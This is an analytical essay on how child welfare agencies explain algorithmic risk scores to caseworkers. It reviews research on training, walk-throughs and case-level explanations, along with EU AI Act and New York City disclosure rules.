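Staff may not understand even clear training material as its writers intended. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2021) reports an eight-month study of a child welfare agency in the American Midwest. The researchers attended 55 meetings and interviewed 20 staff, 17 of whom were unaware that they were working with algorithms, although they used two daily.

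One tool was the Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths assessment (CANS). Caseworkers rate a foster child's behaviour and needs, and a formula turns the ratings into the payment for the foster parents. The training material describes CANS as an algorithm and explains its purposes, and all the agency's child welfare workers were certified to use it. The other tool was 7ei, a list of seven headings about trauma that teams discuss and score together. Neither is a predictive risk score like Douglas County's.

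The 85% figure is easy to misread, because most of the staff were familiar with the tool. Seventeen of the 20 also quickly recognised CANS as the "rate-setting tool", and everyone realised it was an algorithm once the interviewer asked directly. One consultant answered, "Yes, okay! Right! Because we put in the scores, and it generates the rate." Eighteen knew that caseworkers adjusted the ratings to get foster parents more money, which is hard to do without a fair idea of how the tool works. They lacked the word "algorithm" and a clear picture of who in the agency managed the tool.

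Saxena and colleagues conclude that practitioners do not trust algorithms that nobody has explained well to them, but their own interviews fit this poorly. The practitioners who failed to recognise CANS as an algorithm also failed to recognise 7ei as one, yet they disliked CANS and most of them valued 7ei. They objected to CANS because it tied a child's mental health to money and overlooked past trauma, and they valued 7ei because it helped teams plan what to do for a family. Better documentation might have told staff who ran CANS, but it would not have removed these objections.

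### Information that helps people notice errors

A document may teach staff when to doubt a score, or it may only make them feel better informed. *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2024) provides indirect evidence on which of these happens. The 180 participants were US adults recruited online, not caseworkers, and none of them read a manual or model card. They made decisions with the help of an automated system that was sometimes wrong. One group saw only the system's recommendations. A second also saw background information about the situation that the system had used, a third saw a one-sentence reason for each recommendation, and a fourth saw both.

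Background information and reasons both made people more confident in their decisions, and final decisions agreed with the system about equally often. But people who saw the background information were less inclined to over-rely on the system and better at identifying the conditions in which it went wrong.

One weakness of the comparison is that Srivastava and Feigh took the data for the first two groups from their earlier experiments. They did not randomly assign people across all four groups, so the groups may have differed in who took part.

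For a RED team, the nearest equivalent to the background information would be a list of the records the tool had matched to each person in the household. With that list, a team could see that the stepfather had no file. Staff can learn from a manual that files may be missing, but not which file is missing in a particular case. The experiment is therefore better evidence for showing teams the matched records than for giving them a longer manual.

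### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes much of the screener's list a legal duty for systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 13, the provider, which is usually the developer, must supply instructions for use. These have to cover:

- the system's intended purpose
- the accuracy to expect, and foreseeable circumstances that could affect it
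- where appropriate, performance for specific groups and details of the input data
- information that helps users interpret the output, where applicable
- changes that the provider has planned in advance

The provider owes these instructions to the "deployer", the organisation that uses the system. In child protection this would be the agency, and Article 13 does not require the agency to pass them on to each caseworker. An agency that built its own tool would be both provider and deployer, so it would in effect owe the instructions to itself.

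Articles 14 and 26 come closer to daily work. Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Under Article 26, the deployer must use the system according to the instructions, monitor it, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The deployer must suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk as defined in the Act. Deployers of most high-risk systems that help make decisions about people must also tell those people that the system is being used. Neither article sets a test of whether staff have understood the instructions, so an agency could run a sound training course without finding out whether it worked.

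These duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. It postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, as the law firm Cuatrecasas and the Slovenian regulator AKOS report.

It is also unclear whether they will ever apply to child protection screening, which Annex III does not name. The closest entry covers systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential public benefits and services, or to grant, reduce or withdraw them. This entry might cover a tool that chose families for voluntary support, but it fits a tool that helps decide whom to investigate less well, because families do not apply to be investigated. Annex III also covers systems that rank emergency calls, and systems that the police, or someone acting for them, use to assess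 a person's risk of becoming a crime victim. An ordinary neglect report to a social services hotline may fall outside both. A European agency with a tool like Douglas County's could plausibly argue either that Annex III covers it or that it does not.

### New York City's yearly disclosures

New York City law requires agencies to publish information about their algorithms every year. They must describe each tool's use and purpose, its datasets and any vendor involvement, according to the City of New York's *Algorithmic Tools Compliance Report*. The New York City Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) lists 86 tools for 2025, including six from the Administration for Children's Services (ACS), the city's child protection agency.

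The oldest of the six has been in use since 2018. On the tenth day of an investigation, it estimates the chance that someone will make a substantiated allegation of physical or sexual abuse of the child within 24 months. ACS opens about 50,000 investigations a year but has the staff to give only about 3,000 an extra quality review, so it picks those with the highest estimates. Neither the reviewers nor the investigators see the scores.

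The entry precisely states the predicted outcome and gives the years and number of records used to build the model, but it omits the model's accuracy, error rates by group and list of variables. Some of this missing information became public only because the news outlet The Markup obtained an internal audit through a records request. *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025) reports that the model used 279 variables, including the family's neighbourhood, the mother's age and the caretaker's physical and mental health. The city's entry for 2024 had described the inputs only as administrative data about "prior and current child welfare involvement", such as earlier investigations and time in foster care, so few readers would have guessed that a family's neighbourhood affected its score.

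The two accounts also differ on the training data. The Markup describes cases from 2013 and 2014, while New York City Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2025) gives April 2014 to April 2016. The accounts may refer to different versions of the tool, but a reader has no way to check.

ACS has since retrained the model on 815,284 records from 2012 to 2022, nearly six times as many as before. It also changed how it tests the model, which may matter more than the number of records. ACS tested the earlier version on investigations that closed after the training period, which resembles real use because the agency always applies a model built on old cases to new ones. It tested the new version on a fifth of the records from the same years. ACS states that no family appears in both the training and test data for two of its other models, but it doesn't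 say so for this one. If families overlap, the model could look more accurate than it is, because it would be tested on families in its training data. Without an accuracy figure, the public cannot tell whether any of this made a difference.

Caseworkers are hardly better informed than the public. The Markup reports that after a review, a senior specialist may call an "action meeting" and direct investigators to take steps they might otherwise have skipped. ACS does not tell caseworkers that the algorithm flagged the case, so they could easily assume that a colleague had read the file and found something alarming. According to the internal audit, predictions of severe harm "are more likely to be incorrect than correct" because such harm is so rare. There can be a good reason to hide scores, and Douglas County withheld them from investigators to protect their clinical judgement. But investigators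 who don't know that an algorithm prompted the meeting can't allow for its errors.

The city also labels the tool "informative", which it defines to mean that employees use or disregard the output at will, but reviewers and investigators who never see the output can't do either.

In Defector's *New York's Use Of AI For Family Policing* (2026), Sohini Desai criticises the disclosures for lacking detail on the training data and on how caseworkers use the algorithms. The criticism about training data is only partly fair, because the latest entry gives the training years and record counts, but she is right about caseworkers' use. The city added questions to its reporting form for 2025, including one on how often staff use each tool, after holding four feedback sessions in Queens public libraries with 10 to 30 people at each. Those sessions were for the public, and a caseworker would have asked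 for different things.

### Whether publication earns trust

Agencies that favour openness often expect it to build trust. In *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services calls clear communication with everyone involved critical "to maintain trust and prevent misuse," but the summary offers no evidence that communication has this effect. A manager in Larimer County gave a different reason in an Associated Press story carried by Medical Xpress (2022). The county planned to show families their scores if it went ahead with its tool, because "It's their life and their history," and he considered it unethical not to. His argument is stronger because it would hold even if seeing the scores made families trust the county less.

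According to Defector, ACS has taken the opposite position, that the algorithms need no public oversight because they only prioritise cases for staff to review.

Published documentation can earn trust only if people read it. New York had disclosed the ACS tool in its yearly reports, yet several lawyers, advocates and parents first heard of it from The Markup. Allegheny County had detailed documentation online, but its own screeners still had little idea how their tool worked.

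People can also trust a publication they have not read. Staff at the Midwestern agency often defended 7ei by citing "the study" that showed it worked. An independent study had found better placement outcomes for teams that used 7ei, but when Saxena and colleagues asked for it, only the program director could find it. The staff may well have been right about 7ei, but a badly designed study that reported the same result would have reassured them just as much.

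When people do read the details, their trust may fall. Parents who learned from The Markup which factors counted were alarmed, though it interviewed parents with experience of ACS investigations, who are not representative of the city. Lower trust is not necessarily bad. The ACS audit found that most flags would be wrong, but also that the model had predicted past harm better than the agency's earlier criteria, such as whether the child was under one year old. Someone who read both findings could reasonably trust the tool to choose cases for a second look but refuse to treat a flag as evidence against a family. The Allegheny summary is less useful for reaching such a judgment because its three main conclusions all favour the tool and none includes an error rate.

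The best argument for keeping details of the score from staff is that they might manipulate it, as the designers in Allegheny feared. This happened with CANS, whose users knew that higher ratings meant higher payments and raised the ratings. But caseworkers entered those ratings themselves, and a child could lose a foster home if the payment was low. In Douglas County, the score comes mostly from old records and triggers nothing automatically, so staff have less reason to manipulate it and fewer ways to do so. They could still leave a relative off the report, but an agency could guard against that by checking the household list instead of hiding the score's components from staff.

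## What walk-throughs and training sessions teach

If caseworkers don't read the documentation, a training session is the agency's best chance to explain the score to them. A session can include a walk-through, in which a trainer runs the tool on example cases while staff watch.

No controlled study appears to have tested a screen-share walk-through with caseworkers. Such a study would give some staff the walk-through and others a different introduction, then test both groups on cases with reliable scores and cases with unreliable ones. For now, the evidence comes from psychology experiments on other tasks, staff surveys, and online experiments in which people practised with a predictive model.

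### The choices a trainer makes

Suppose a trainer has an hour on a video call with eight new screeners, whose county uses the Douglas County model. She shows them a report from last year about a child with a long history, which scored 20. She points to the family's earlier reports, explains that they raised the score, and adds that the child entered foster care four months later. She shows two more cases that scored 20 and ended the same way, then asks for questions.

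The screeners would probably leave with a good opinion of the tool but little idea of when to doubt it, partly because of the cases the trainer chose. In Douglas County, about 35 of every 100 children who score 20 are later removed. If the trainer had picked three of them at random, the chance that all three had been removed would have been about 4% (0.35 × 0.35 × 0.35).

She could have given the same demonstration with a tool that assigned scores from 1 to 20 at random. About one in twenty of the children who later entered care would still have scored 20, and she would need to find only three of them. Trust that staff gain this way would not fall if the model got worse, so it fails Jacovi and colleagues' test for warranted trust.

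People also judge a tool by whoever presents it. For *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018), an evaluation of how the county introduced its tool, the consulting firm Hornby Zeller Associates interviewed a family court judge who had attended a public presentation. She said she lacked the knowledge to examine the algorithm but had confidence in the people who presented it. That is understandable, but equally impressive presenters could have persuaded her to trust a worse model. The essay *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that belief in a source's authority could also make people overrate their own understanding. If a developer presents the tool, they know the model's weaknesses best but may want it to succeed, while an experienced screener knows what real cases look like but may pass on a mistaken theory about criminal records.

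The screeners in this example did not have to give an answer before the score appeared, so none of them found out that they would have guessed 9 or would have closed the report. This is easy to fix on a video call, where everyone can type an answer into the chat and send it at the same moment. Guessing the score teaches screeners how the model behaves, which Allegheny's screeners had largely learned by betting with one another. They can see whether the score changes their judgment, and whether it should, if they instead decide whether to investigate and write down why. Allegheny's software kept a similar record in real cases by locking a screener's own ratings of risk and safety once she had viewed the score.

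Only the trainer used the tool. She also did the skilled parts of the job, such as checking which records the tool had matched to each person, and may have done them too quickly for anyone to notice. The only feedback the screeners got was what happened to each child, and a single outcome can't show whether a score was sound. They would have learned more from the removal rate among all children with the same score, and from hearing whether the records in each case were complete.

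### Mistaking familiarity for understanding

People often think they understand how something works until they have to explain it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how Rozenblit and Keil demonstrated it in 2002. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep knowledge, and then rated how well they understood 48 things, such as can openers and zippers. They wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them worked, tried a question that required understanding the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Then they rated their understanding again.

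Participants rated their understanding of the mechanisms lower after trying to explain them than before. They overrated themselves more on mechanisms than on facts such as national capitals, stories such as film plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

The difference between mechanisms and procedures matters for training because a walk-through mostly teaches a procedure. Staff who have watched one may know how to open the tool and read the number, but they may mistake this for knowing how the model arrives at that number. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone pairing a phone with a speaker who asks, "How does this work?" They want instructions, not an explanation of radio waves. A screener who ticks "I understand how the tool works" on a questionnaire could mean either kind of understanding.

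Rozenblit and Keil did not study caseworkers. They found the illusion of understanding most robust where people can see a mechanism at work, as with a zipper, and nobody can watch a regression add up 460 inputs. Staff might therefore overrate their understanding of a risk score less. But a shared screen makes the score seem more like a visible mechanism, because it shows the earlier reports beside the high number and the trainer supplies a simple story that connects them.

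A trainer can check for the illusion by asking a screener to explain a score aloud, including which facts on the screen the model used, which it ignored, and how the score would change if the father's records were missing. The Douglas County teams had all received three hours of training, but some of them still thought the model used criminal records. Questions like these might have revealed that misunderstanding.

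Explaining would not have corrected the mistake by itself, since people can explain a false theory fluently. A loss of confidence may also be too general to help. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* reports that after people explain how one thing works, such as a zipper, they rate their understanding of unrelated things, such as speedometers, lower. A screener who loses confidence after such an exercise may still not know what she got wrong, so the trainer has to tell her.

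### Mistaking watching for practice

Watching a demonstration can also make people overrate what they can do. *Easier Seen Than Done* (Kardas and O'Brien, 2018) first showed this with the trick of pulling a tablecloth from under a set of dishes. In an online study, 1,003 people rated their chances of success on a single attempt from 1 to 7. Those who had watched a clip of the trick 20 times averaged 3.91, compared with 3.12 for those who had watched it once. Reading written instructions for a minute instead of five seconds made no significant difference, nor did extra time to think.

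Three further experiments compared what people predicted with how they performed.

| Task | Prediction after 1 viewing | Prediction after 20 viewings | Result after 1 viewing | Result after 20 viewings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dart throw (0 to 100 points) | 34.2 | 43.6 | 26.8 | 21.2 |
| Moonwalk (judges' rating, 1 to 10) | 3.2 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Tracing a maze on a trackpad (% match) | 56.4 | 67.8 | 48.1 | 49.2 |

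On every task, people who had watched 20 times predicted significantly better results, but their actual results were not significantly different.

In the last experiment, 145 museum visitors watched someone juggle bowling pins 20 times and rated how much they had learned. They then spent a minute either writing an explanation of how the juggler did it, reading the size and weight of the pins, or holding the pins without juggling them. Holding the pins lowered the average rating from 3.06 to 2.23 out of 7. The ratings barely changed after writing (2.74 to 2.69) or reading (2.92 to 2.79).

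Asking people to explain something made them less confident in their understanding in Rozenblit and Keil's studies, but in this study it did not reduce their confidence in what they had learned to do. A trainer who wants to correct both kinds of overconfidence probably has to ask trainees for an explanation and also have them try the task themselves.

These experiments did not involve caseworkers either. They tested people's first attempts at physical skills, usually after they had watched one short clip many times. Kardas and O'Brien think the illusion arises because viewers can see an action but can't feel what it is like to perform it, and reading a risk score involves little such feeling. The maze game is the closest to office work, but even there the player had to move a finger down to make the line go up.

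But screening has difficulties that a viewer would miss. A trainer picks a tidy case and reads the file beforehand, while a screener has a caller who doesn't know the stepfather's surname, a history with gaps, and other reports waiting. Ten minutes with a messy file would plausibly make people less confident, as holding the pins did, but this still needs testing. Kardas and O'Brien also suspect that instructors overestimate how much a demonstration teaches, because instructors notice subtleties that novices miss.

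### What Allegheny County asked its screeners

Allegheny County trained its call screeners before it launched its tool in August 2016. The trainers explained how predictive modelling works, how to produce and interpret a score, and how the screening process would change. They also used case scenarios to show when to search for more data and how to apply it. Hornby Zeller Associates surveyed the screeners in September 2016, when 16 of 21 replied, and again in early 2017, when 18 replied.

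In the first survey, 11 of the 16 respondents said the training had prepared them somewhat or very well, three had no opinion, and two said it had prepared them to a limited degree or not at all. Of the 14 who named the most helpful part, five chose the explanation of how the county would apply predictive analytics and four chose the case scenarios. One screener wanted more training, and another thought a handout would have been enough.

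The figures on preparation may be unreliable. The appendix they come from gives exactly the same counts for a separate question about whether the training had improved people's understanding of the tool. A chart in the main text shows different percentages, so someone may have copied the wrong column.

The follow-up survey asked about understanding and confidence separately.

| Follow-up survey, 18 screeners | Number |
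|---|---|
| Agreed that they were adequately prepared to use the tool | 17 (one gave no answer) |
| Agreed that they understood what the score predicts | 17 |
| Agreed that they understood how the score should inform decisions | 17 |
| Agreed that they understood the data behind the score | 16 |
| Were confident in the research behind the tool | 11 |
| Were confident that the tool assesses risk accurately | 9 |
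| Had seen scores that seemed inaccurate at least occasionally | 15 |

Almost everyone felt prepared, but only half trusted the tool's accuracy, so the training had not simply made them believe in it. It is harder to tell whether their doubts were justified. One screener sensibly objected that the tool couldn't take account of a family that was improving with the help of services. But screeners who reported scores that "seemed inaccurate" could only compare them with their own view of the family. Many also said they liked the tool because it validated their decisions, which is a poor reason to trust it.

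The survey did not test whether the 17 people who said they understood what the score predicts could say what that was. Comments from other staff suggest that some could not. One said the score is not about the current allegation, which "needs to be said often because people forget." Another explained that "risk" in the tool meant the chance of a later report or a foster placement, while staff normally used the word to mean imminent danger of serious harm. So a screener could sincerely agree that she understood the score while thinking of the wrong kind of risk.

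The evaluators may have got the same point wrong. Immediately after the comment about people forgetting, they write that the score takes the current allegation into account, but the type of allegation began to count only in 2018, after both surveys. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues later found that most staff still knew very little about how the tool worked. Their finding does not prove that the earlier survey answers were wrong, because the model had changed by then and some of the staff probably had too. But it is what one would expect if screeners had been rating their ability to operate the tool.

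Eleven of the 18 screeners also said in the surveys that they rarely or never went back to search the records more thoroughly after a high score. Most of those who explained why said they had already searched before running the tool, which is reasonable if that first search was thorough. But before the launch, some screeners had told the evaluators that they checked the county's data warehouse for fewer than half of reports.

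Hornby Zeller Associates advised the county to increase "user buy-in" and suggested, as a possible target, that 85% of screeners report using the tool always or almost always by the end of March 2018. In the follow-up survey, seven of 18 said they used it always or mostly. The county could reach that target by teaching staff to follow every score, even one the tool had calculated without the stepfather's file.

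### When staff ignore the tool

In *Decision-Making in the Age of the Algorithm*, a small British study of practitioners in children's services, Thea Snow found that more than a third ignored the algorithmic tool and that deferring to it was very uncommon. She therefore asked what would help more of them combine its advice with their own expertise, which she calls "artificing". She recommends that agencies consider the wider pressures on staff when introducing a tool, help staff understand it, and respect their freedom to decide.

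This is good advice if an agency's main problem is that staff ignore a useful tool. Snow's emphasis on freedom also fits the experience in Allegheny, where workers who had to justify each override eventually stopped arguing. But she expects understanding the tool to make practitioners more likely to incorporate its advice, and sometimes it should make them less likely to. A screener who learns that a score leaves out the allegation has good reason to give it less weight when a child describes abuse. And in a small study, a third of practitioners may be only a handful of people, so the figure is weak evidence of how common it is for staff to ignore such tools.

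### Practising on past cases

Staff might learn better by making decisions than by watching a trainer make them. Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* that designers of such training should first decide what staff need to be able to do, then how to measure it, and finally what to teach. The abilities they list include spotting cases where the model may be more or less reliable.

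The researchers sketched two exercises, using the Allegheny tool as their example. In one, screeners decide old cases with the help of the score and get immediate feedback. In the other, they guess scores and find out how close they were. The researchers did not plan to develop full training materials for Allegheny, so the sketches show what practice could look like but not whether it works.

Feedback is the hard part of the first exercise. Suppose the software marks a decision to investigate as correct only if the child was later removed from home. It would mark a screener wrong for investigating a credible allegation of sexual abuse if the child could safely stay at home. Over many cases, she would learn to imitate the model. The researchers acknowledge this problem and want workers to help design better measures.

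*Training Towards Critical Use* avoids the problem by looking at how people reason. Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues (2023) define "critical use" as the ability to weigh a prediction against knowledge the human has but the model lacks. In a randomised online experiment on child maltreatment screening, they gave novices accelerated, low-stakes practice at making decisions with a model's help. The novices came to disagree with the model in patterns similar to those of experienced workers. Their written reasons showed that they used the case narratives, which were not available to the model, to learn when to rely on its predictions.

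This experiment comes closer to a caseworker's job than any of the others here, and it suggests that people can learn part of the skill without years of experience. But matching experienced workers is a modest standard. Allegheny's screeners caught real errors, but nobody knows whether they were right to discount high scores in custody disputes. Novices who learn to disagree with the score in the same cases may have acquired good judgment, the profession's habits, or some of each. An agency could tell these apart by adding practice cases with known data errors, where disagreeing with the score is clearly right.

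Staff may also benefit from starting practice before they see live scores. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), which concerns AI assistance in cancer diagnosis, argues that learners can better evaluate each prediction if they begin real work with a more accurate understanding of the task. The same should hold for screening, though trainee screeners will find that understanding harder to develop because so few of their cases have a clear right answer.

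### Reminding people what the model can't see

Trainers often have to explain that a model lacks information that staff have. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2023) tested whether reminders help. The 664 participants were American adults recruited online to predict house prices.

Each participant saw eight facts about a house and a model's estimate of its price, then predicted the price. The researchers had deliberately built the model without three of those facts: the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating, and a rating of the materials and finish. Everyone practised on 12 houses, learning the true price after each one, and then predicted the prices of 12 more without feedback. One group received no reminders. Another read a notice at the start listing the three facts the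 model lacked. The third group read the same notice and also saw those facts highlighted for every house.

The constant reminders changed how people combined the model's estimate with the three missing facts. The researchers fitted a regression of each participant's prediction on these inputs. Its error was almost half as large in the group with constant reminders, so those people's predictions followed this combination more closely. The change came entirely from participants who had spent a lot of time browsing homes for sale. Without constant reminders, many of them seem to have relied on their own judgment of the house and given the model less weight.

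However, accuracy did not improve significantly. On average, participants' estimates were closer to the true price than the model's, by about $17,500 with no reminders, $15,600 with the single notice and $20,200 with constant reminders. These differences could easily be due to chance.

The single notice may even have done harm. Among people with less experience browsing homes, those who read it made larger errors than those who had no reminders. The effect is small and barely statistically significant (an estimate of 0.035 with a standard error of 0.018), so it may not replicate. Holstein and colleagues suggest that the notice lowered people's trust in the model without helping them use it better. One experienced participant who had read the notice wrote that the model's predictions had not helped at all, "especially since they were missing information."

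County training can easily resemble the single notice if a trainer mentions only once that the score ignores the current report and staff then use the tool for years. A line beside each score listing what it leaves out would be closer to the constant reminders and would take little to add.

The type of heating predicts a house's price fairly well by itself, but adding it improved the model's accuracy by less than one percentage point, because the other facts already provided most of the same information. A person who adjusts the model's estimate for the heating can therefore count that information twice. Participants mostly avoided this mistake, perhaps because they learned from feedback during practice that heating made little difference.

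Screeners don't get that feedback. Suppose a caller describes an empty fridge. The Douglas County model has no information about the fridge, but it has 218 facts about public benefits, which are likely to reflect the family's poverty. A team that raises its estimate of long-run risk because of the fridge may be counting poverty twice. The empty fridge could still be a good reason to visit this week.

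Reminders might be more useful in screening than they were for house prices. Participants had only eight facts to read and saw the true price after every practice house, so even those without reminders soon learned that bathrooms and materials mattered. Holstein and colleagues expect reminders to help more where people face hundreds of facts and get no quick feedback. But their participants saw the missing facts as neat values in a table, whereas a screener has to judge how serious a caller's story is, which nobody can highlight for her in advance.

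### Showing a score that is wrong

A trainer can also teach the limits of a score by showing it fail. Suppose the trainer on the video call plans a second session with four cases. Before each score appears, the screeners send in their decisions and reasons, and one screener takes control of the screen.

- A child scores 20 and later enters foster care.
- Another child scores 20 and is still at home two years later.
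- A child scores 4 because the caller didn't know the stepfather's date of birth. With the date filled in, the score is 15.
- A child with no history scores 1, but describes sexual abuse.

The second case is not an error, since most children with that score stay at home. The third score is wrong because a record is missing, and the screeners can learn what to check. In the fourth, the tool may be working perfectly, but its score isn't relevant to the question the team has to decide. Larimer County's trainers discussed a case much like the fourth. If a trainer called all of these "mistakes", staff would learn only that the tool is sometimes wrong, which most of them already believe.

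In a county like Douglas, where the tool runs overnight, the trainer would need to prepare both scores for the third case in advance. Agencies should have real examples to draw on. In Allegheny's first months, some screeners doubted the accuracy of scores when a client's identification number appeared twice in a report, and the tool produced no score when numbers were missing. The county fixed both problems in November 2016. Screenshots of those reports would have made good training material.

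Showing failures can also make people distrust a tool too much. In the house price experiment, one participant concluded that the model was "completely off" and started to ignore it after the practice phase. Screeners who see three awkward cases out of four could react the same way, because they might assume that the tool fails that often. The trainer can reduce this risk by telling them that she chose those cases for their problems, and then showing them 20 more drawn at random from the county's files.

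## Explanations shown beside the score

Even a well-trained screener may not know why a particular family scored 16. One Douglas County team attributed a score to the parents' drinking, although the tool did not use the report that mentioned it. A case-level explanation, which lists the facts that raised or lowered the score beside it, could have let the team correct this mistake in seconds, but they could also have misread the explanation.

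### Splitting a score into contributions

A linear model like Douglas County's is easy to take apart. Each fact's contribution is its weight multiplied by the distance between this child's value and the average value:

contribution = b × (x − average x)

The contributions add up to the difference between this child's log-odds of removal and those of a child who is average on every fact. In this invented example, the average child has log-odds of −2.5, or a 7.6% probability of removal.

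| Fact | Weight | This child | Average child | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past referrals | 0.15 | 3 | 5 | −0.30 |
| Sibling's earlier foster placement (1 = yes, 0 = no) | 1.2 | 1 | 0.1 | +1.08 |
| Age in years | −0.06 | 7 | 8 | +0.06 |
| Total | | | | +0.84 |

This child's log-odds are −2.5 + 0.84 = −1.66, a probability of 16%. A screen that draws contributions as bars might show the sibling's placement as a long red bar and the three past referrals as a shorter blue bar pointing towards lower risk.

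The blue bar compares the child's three referrals, or earlier reports of possible abuse, only with the average of five, so it shows them lowering the estimate. A screener could easily take this for a mistake, because to her three referrals are a warning sign. The model's weight on referrals is positive, so every referral raises the score. The child's probability would be 11% with no past referrals and 26% with seven. MIT News' *Making machine learning more useful to high-stakes decision makers* reports the same example from the computer scientist Alexandra Zytek, who warns that a screener may then distrust a model that is working correctly.

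The bar can change colour while the score stays the same. If the developers measured from another county's average of two referrals, the contribution would become 0.15 × (3 − 2) = +0.15, and the bar would turn red. The starting point would fall by as much as the contribution rose, so the child would still score 16%. Printing "3 past referrals (average: 5)" beside the bar would prevent much of this confusion.

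### An exact account of a wrong score

Contributions can describe a model's arithmetic perfectly even when the model is bad. If someone scrambled the 460 weights in the Douglas County model, its scores would be worthless, but the formula would still divide each score exactly into contributions, and the bars would look just as tidy. A screener might notice something absurd, such as a sibling's foster placement lowering the risk, but she would be unlikely to notice that a weight of 0.15 should have been 0.05.

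The facts may also be wrong. If the system failed to match a stepfather to his records, he would count as having no earlier reports. Zero is below average, so his missing history could appear as a blue bar that accurately reflects the calculation but misrepresents the family.

A fact can also contribute to the score without causing the risk. The model relies on facts that tend to accompany removal, so a family's cash assistance may raise its score because poor families have more contact with the agency. Stopping the payments would lower the score but would hardly make the child safer. An Allegheny call screener similarly thought that receiving mental health care should not necessarily count against parents who were keeping up with treatment.

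Overlapping facts make it even less safe to read the bars as causes. When two facts carry nearly the same information, the lasso may put most of the weight on one and none on the other, so a fact with no bar can still be closely related to removal.

### Sibyl and the screeners who tried it

*Sibyl* describes how Zytek and colleagues built explanations for the Larimer County model with 19 of the county's social workers and supervisors. The researchers first watched three teams decide seven to nine old reports each, with only the score to help them. All three teams had reservations about using the score. One team said they did not know enough about what it meant and wished they knew how the model had reached it.

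The researchers then designed five displays:

- Case-Specific Details gives each fact a red or blue bar for its contribution.
- Sandbox lets the user change up to four facts and see the new score.
- Similar Cases shows what happened to earlier children with similar records.
- Factor Importance ranks the facts by how much the model's accuracy depends on them.
- Factor Distributions shows the typical facts at each score and the percentage of children removed.

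They calculated the bars with SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), a method based on game theory for dividing a prediction among the facts behind it. For a linear model, if we treat the facts as independent, SHAP gives the formula above.

In interviews, screeners rejected Similar Cases because their profession discourages basing decisions on cases that look alike, which can create bias or self-fulfilling prophecies. The researchers therefore left Similar Cases out of the formal tests. Screeners also worried that colleagues would take the Sandbox as advice on what to change in a family, although some had earlier asked for that information. They thought the Sandbox could be useful to supervisors reviewing past decisions.

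Thirteen screeners took part in the main test. They watched a short video about the tool, then worked through up to seven cases that combined real allegations (with names changed) and artificial family records. For each case, they chose whether to investigate and answered questions about the score and the displays. Across 73 case analyses, they marked Case-Specific Details as helpful in 91.8%, Factor Distributions in 20.5%, and the Sandbox in 16.4%. No one marked Factor Importance as helpful.

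MIT News reported the first figure as "more than 90 percent of the screeners" and added that the display generally increased trust. But the 91.8% is a share of case analyses, so the same screener could be counted seven times. The claim about trust has even less support, because every participant had the explanations and there was no comparison group with the score alone.

The screeners' written answers about trust are more informative. Of the 53 answers that Zytek and colleagues analysed, 41 gave reasons for trusting the model and 12 for doubting it. Twenty-one of the 41 mentioned something on the details page. The most common reason, given in ten answers, was that the score agreed with the screener's own intuition, which is as weak a reason here as it was for the Douglas County teams. Five answers cited the number of factors listed, such as "very few risk factors". A short list may mean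 low risk or that the tool found few records. Some of the doubts were better founded. Three people distrusted a score because the model had missed a key fact about the case.

The test could not measure whether the explanations improved anyone's decisions, because the artificial records had no real outcomes to compare them with. MIT News reported that the team planned a quantitative study of decisions on real cases before deploying the tool.

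One finding hints that explanations may not make people examine cases more closely. Before testing Sibyl on screeners, the researchers tested it on 12 data scientists and social scientists, who reported using the model "a lot" or "a great deal" in 46.4% of cases, compared with 15.6% for the screeners. One of the scientists admitted using a score to justify screening out a report without exploring the factors in detail. The screeners could rely on their own expertise, and a new recruit might behave more like the scientists.

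Wording mattered more than the researchers had expected. The model's raw inputs were hard to interpret, even though linear models are supposed to be easy to interpret. It stored a child's age both as a number and as a set of age bands, so one band could have a large bar while the number had almost no bar. The team merged such inputs and added up their contributions. They also replaced "child has siblings: false" with "child does not have siblings", and cut the default list from more than 400 factors to the ten with the largest contributions.

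Under the heading "protective factors", one participant noticed a large blue bar for two parents with missing dates of birth, "which I can't imagine is protective." The missing dates almost certainly weren't protective, but in a county that needs a date of birth to match people to their files, that bar could be the most useful one on the page. It might mean that the tool had scored the family without the parents' histories. Screeners use "protective factors" for things like a reliable grandmother, so the bar seemed to make no sense under that heading.

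### What Allegheny workers wanted to see

In *Why Do I Care What's Similar?*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) showed 12 Allegheny call screeners and supervisors ten ideas for a new interface, though not everyone had time to see them all. They did this on the same site visits where they learned how staff worked with the existing tool.

| Idea | Workers who thought it at least somewhat helpful |
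|---|---|
| Add or remove facts and see the score change | 8 of 8 |
| Point out facts the worker may have overlooked | 6 of 7 |
| List facts the tool did and did not consider | 6 of 8 |
| Show outcomes of similar past cases | 6 of 9 |
| Show outcomes of the worker's own past decisions | 4 of 6 |

These are reactions to sketches, so they show what workers hoped for but not how they would decide. Still, the workers often had good reasons for what they wanted. One call screener saw a sketch that listed a mother's fourth referral as a factor and immediately asked what was in the reports. All four might concern the same incident, or neighbours might be reporting each other in revenge. A bar labelled "past referrals" would not help her unless she could open the reports.

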